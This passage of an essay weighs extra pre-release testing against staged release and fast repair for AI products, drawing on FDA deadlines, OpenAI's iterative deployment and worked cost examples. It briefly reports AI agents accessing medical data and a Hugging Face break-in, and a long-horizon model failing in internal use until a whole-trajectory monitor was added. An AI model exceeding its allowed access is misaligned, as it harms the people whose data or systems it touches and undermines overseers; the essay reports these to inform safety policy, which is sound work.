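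If that is right, the lesson for AI is more about fixed dates than the length of testing. The FDA had usually spent longer on drugs it approved just before the deadline than on those it approved early, yet the early ones had fewer problems in Carpenter's data. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines rush the last stage of a review, when officials decide on the warnings and the plans for managing risk. They also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm overall, since patients get useful drugs sooner.

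An extra month may therefore be worth more if the developer hasn't promised to launch at the end of it. OpenAI gave no new date when it postponed gpt-oss for the second time, so a bad result would not have meant breaking another promise. By contrast, it had already set a May launch date for GPT-4o when it squeezed the most serious safety tests into a week. Carpenter's remedy for the FDA was more staff. Similarly, a developer that hires more testers or buys more computing power might get much of the benefit of a longer delay without the wait.

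### The case for learning from release

OpenAI argues that releasing AI systems can itself make AI safer. In what it calls iterative deployment, it releases a series of gradually more capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says this improves the company's understanding of misuse, gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from AI sooner. It contrasts this approach with the company's treatment of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first held back for fear of misuse.

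Several of OpenAI's best tests came from failures, such as the test of forbidden targets that followed the Hugging Face break-in and the tests of GPT-Live on real voice recordings. In both cases, a longer delay would have postponed what OpenAI learned from the failure.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a new model, designed to work on a task for a long time, that some of the company's staff were using. It failed in ways that the pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored access to a limited group. OpenAI says models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

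OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, but it supports only a cautious version. The company discovered the fault through a small group whose access it could cut off at once, without needing millions of customers. The approach also depends on each model being fairly similar to the last. If a new model can do something dangerous that no earlier one could, earlier models' records are a poor guide to its risks.

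Critics object that when companies learn from failures after launch, the public bears the harm. When Microsoft launched Bing Chat, its vice president Yusuf Mehdi said, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as an example of testing "in the wild", and also cites a warning from nine current and former OpenAI employees about a reckless and secretive culture. Users at least choose to try a new product, but failures have also affected others who made no such choice, including Hugging Face and the relatives of dead people shown in Sora's videos.

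A company that bears only part of the harm will also tend to stop testing too soon. Suppose another month would prevent $5 million of harm and cost the developer $2 million. If the developer would bear only a fifth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, waiting would save it $1 million, so it would launch. For this reason, Jackson argues that governments should be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Other people can learn from a failure only if the developer reports it, and Jackson points out that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed medical data.

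But delay harms the public too. While OpenAI tested GPT-4V in a small pilot, most of the blind people who might have used it had to wait. A regulator might give such losses too little weight because people rarely complain about a product they have never had, although patients' complaints about slow drug reviews are largely why the FDA has review deadlines.

### Choosing between more testing, a staged release and fast repair

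A developer can compare its options with two rough formulas:

value of waiting = chance that the extra testing finds the fault × harm the fault would cause after release − cost of waiting

harm after release = occurrences per day × harm per occurrence × days until everyone has the repair

The first formula assumes that the developer can fix what it finds. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but rough guesses are often enough to rule out an option. The decision can then go in this order:

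1. Name the fault that the extra time is meant to find, and the test that could find it. If nobody can, use the time to devise a new test, because repeating the old ones will probably add little.
2. Estimate how long the fault would go on causing harm after release. Include the time to notice it, to repair it and to get the repair to every user.
3. If people could recover from the harm and the repair would be quick, release the product and monitor it. Decide beforehand what would trigger a return to the previous version, and check that the return works.
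4. If a few occurrences would be tolerable but thousands would not, open the product to a small group first. The rule of three gives the size of the trial. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears once in a million conversations, the group needs to hold about 3 million.
5. If even one occurrence would be unacceptable, keep testing until the results are good enough, with no fixed launch date. If they never are, don't release the product, as OpenAI decided with GPT-6.1 Astra.

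A product can need more than one of these. OpenAI released Astra in stages, for example, and Axios reported that its most powerful hacking abilities would remain limited to a small group of trusted testers. A trial among trusted organisations is good at exposing accidents but not attacks, since few participants will be trying to cause harm. Monitoring also has to continue after the trial. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical failure varied more while one model was on sale than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates during that time may explain some of the variation.

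Comparing the same fault in two products shows the effect of slow repair. Suppose the fault appears once in a million conversations, each product has 10 million conversations a day, and each occurrence does $10,000 of harm. The fault then occurs ten times a day in each product, doing $100,000 of harm. One product runs online, and its developer can notice and repair the fault in five days. The other is a downloadable model like gpt-oss, and people keep using faulty copies for 500 days. Delaying either product by a month costs its developer and users a combined $1 million.

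| Choice | Expected cost, online product | Expected cost, downloadable product |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| Test for another month, with 100,000 more conversations | $1.45 million | $46.2 million |
| Offer it online to 1% of users for a month, then release it fully | $1.04 million | $3.5 million |

The extra month of testing has a 9.5 percent chance of finding the fault in either product. That chance is worth about $48,000 for the online product, far less than the $1 million cost of waiting, and $4.8 million for the downloadable one. With these figures, waiting is worth the cost only if the fault would otherwise stay in use for more than about 105 days. If the testers knew which conversations to try and had a 99 percent chance of finding the fault, that threshold would fall to about ten days.

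The staged release does so well for the downloadable product because 1 percent of users would have 3 million conversations in a month, which gives a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. The developer would have to run this trial on its own servers, since it couldn't take back copies that people had downloaded. If its monitoring caught only one in ten occurrences of the fault, the expected cost would rise from $3.5 million to about $38 million.

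Irreversible harm raises the value of extra testing in much the same way as a slow repair. The online product would fail about 50 times in the five days before it was repaired. If each failure is a mistaken charge that costs $100 to refund, the total is $5,000, and a month's delay would clearly not be worthwhile. If each is a permanent injury, valued at $1 million, the total is $50 million, and the extra month of testing is worth $4.8 million even though the repair is quick. A staged release would still have the lowest expected cost, at about $6.5 million, but a full month of it would injure about three people. A developer unwilling to accept those injuries would have to find the fault in testing or hold the product back.
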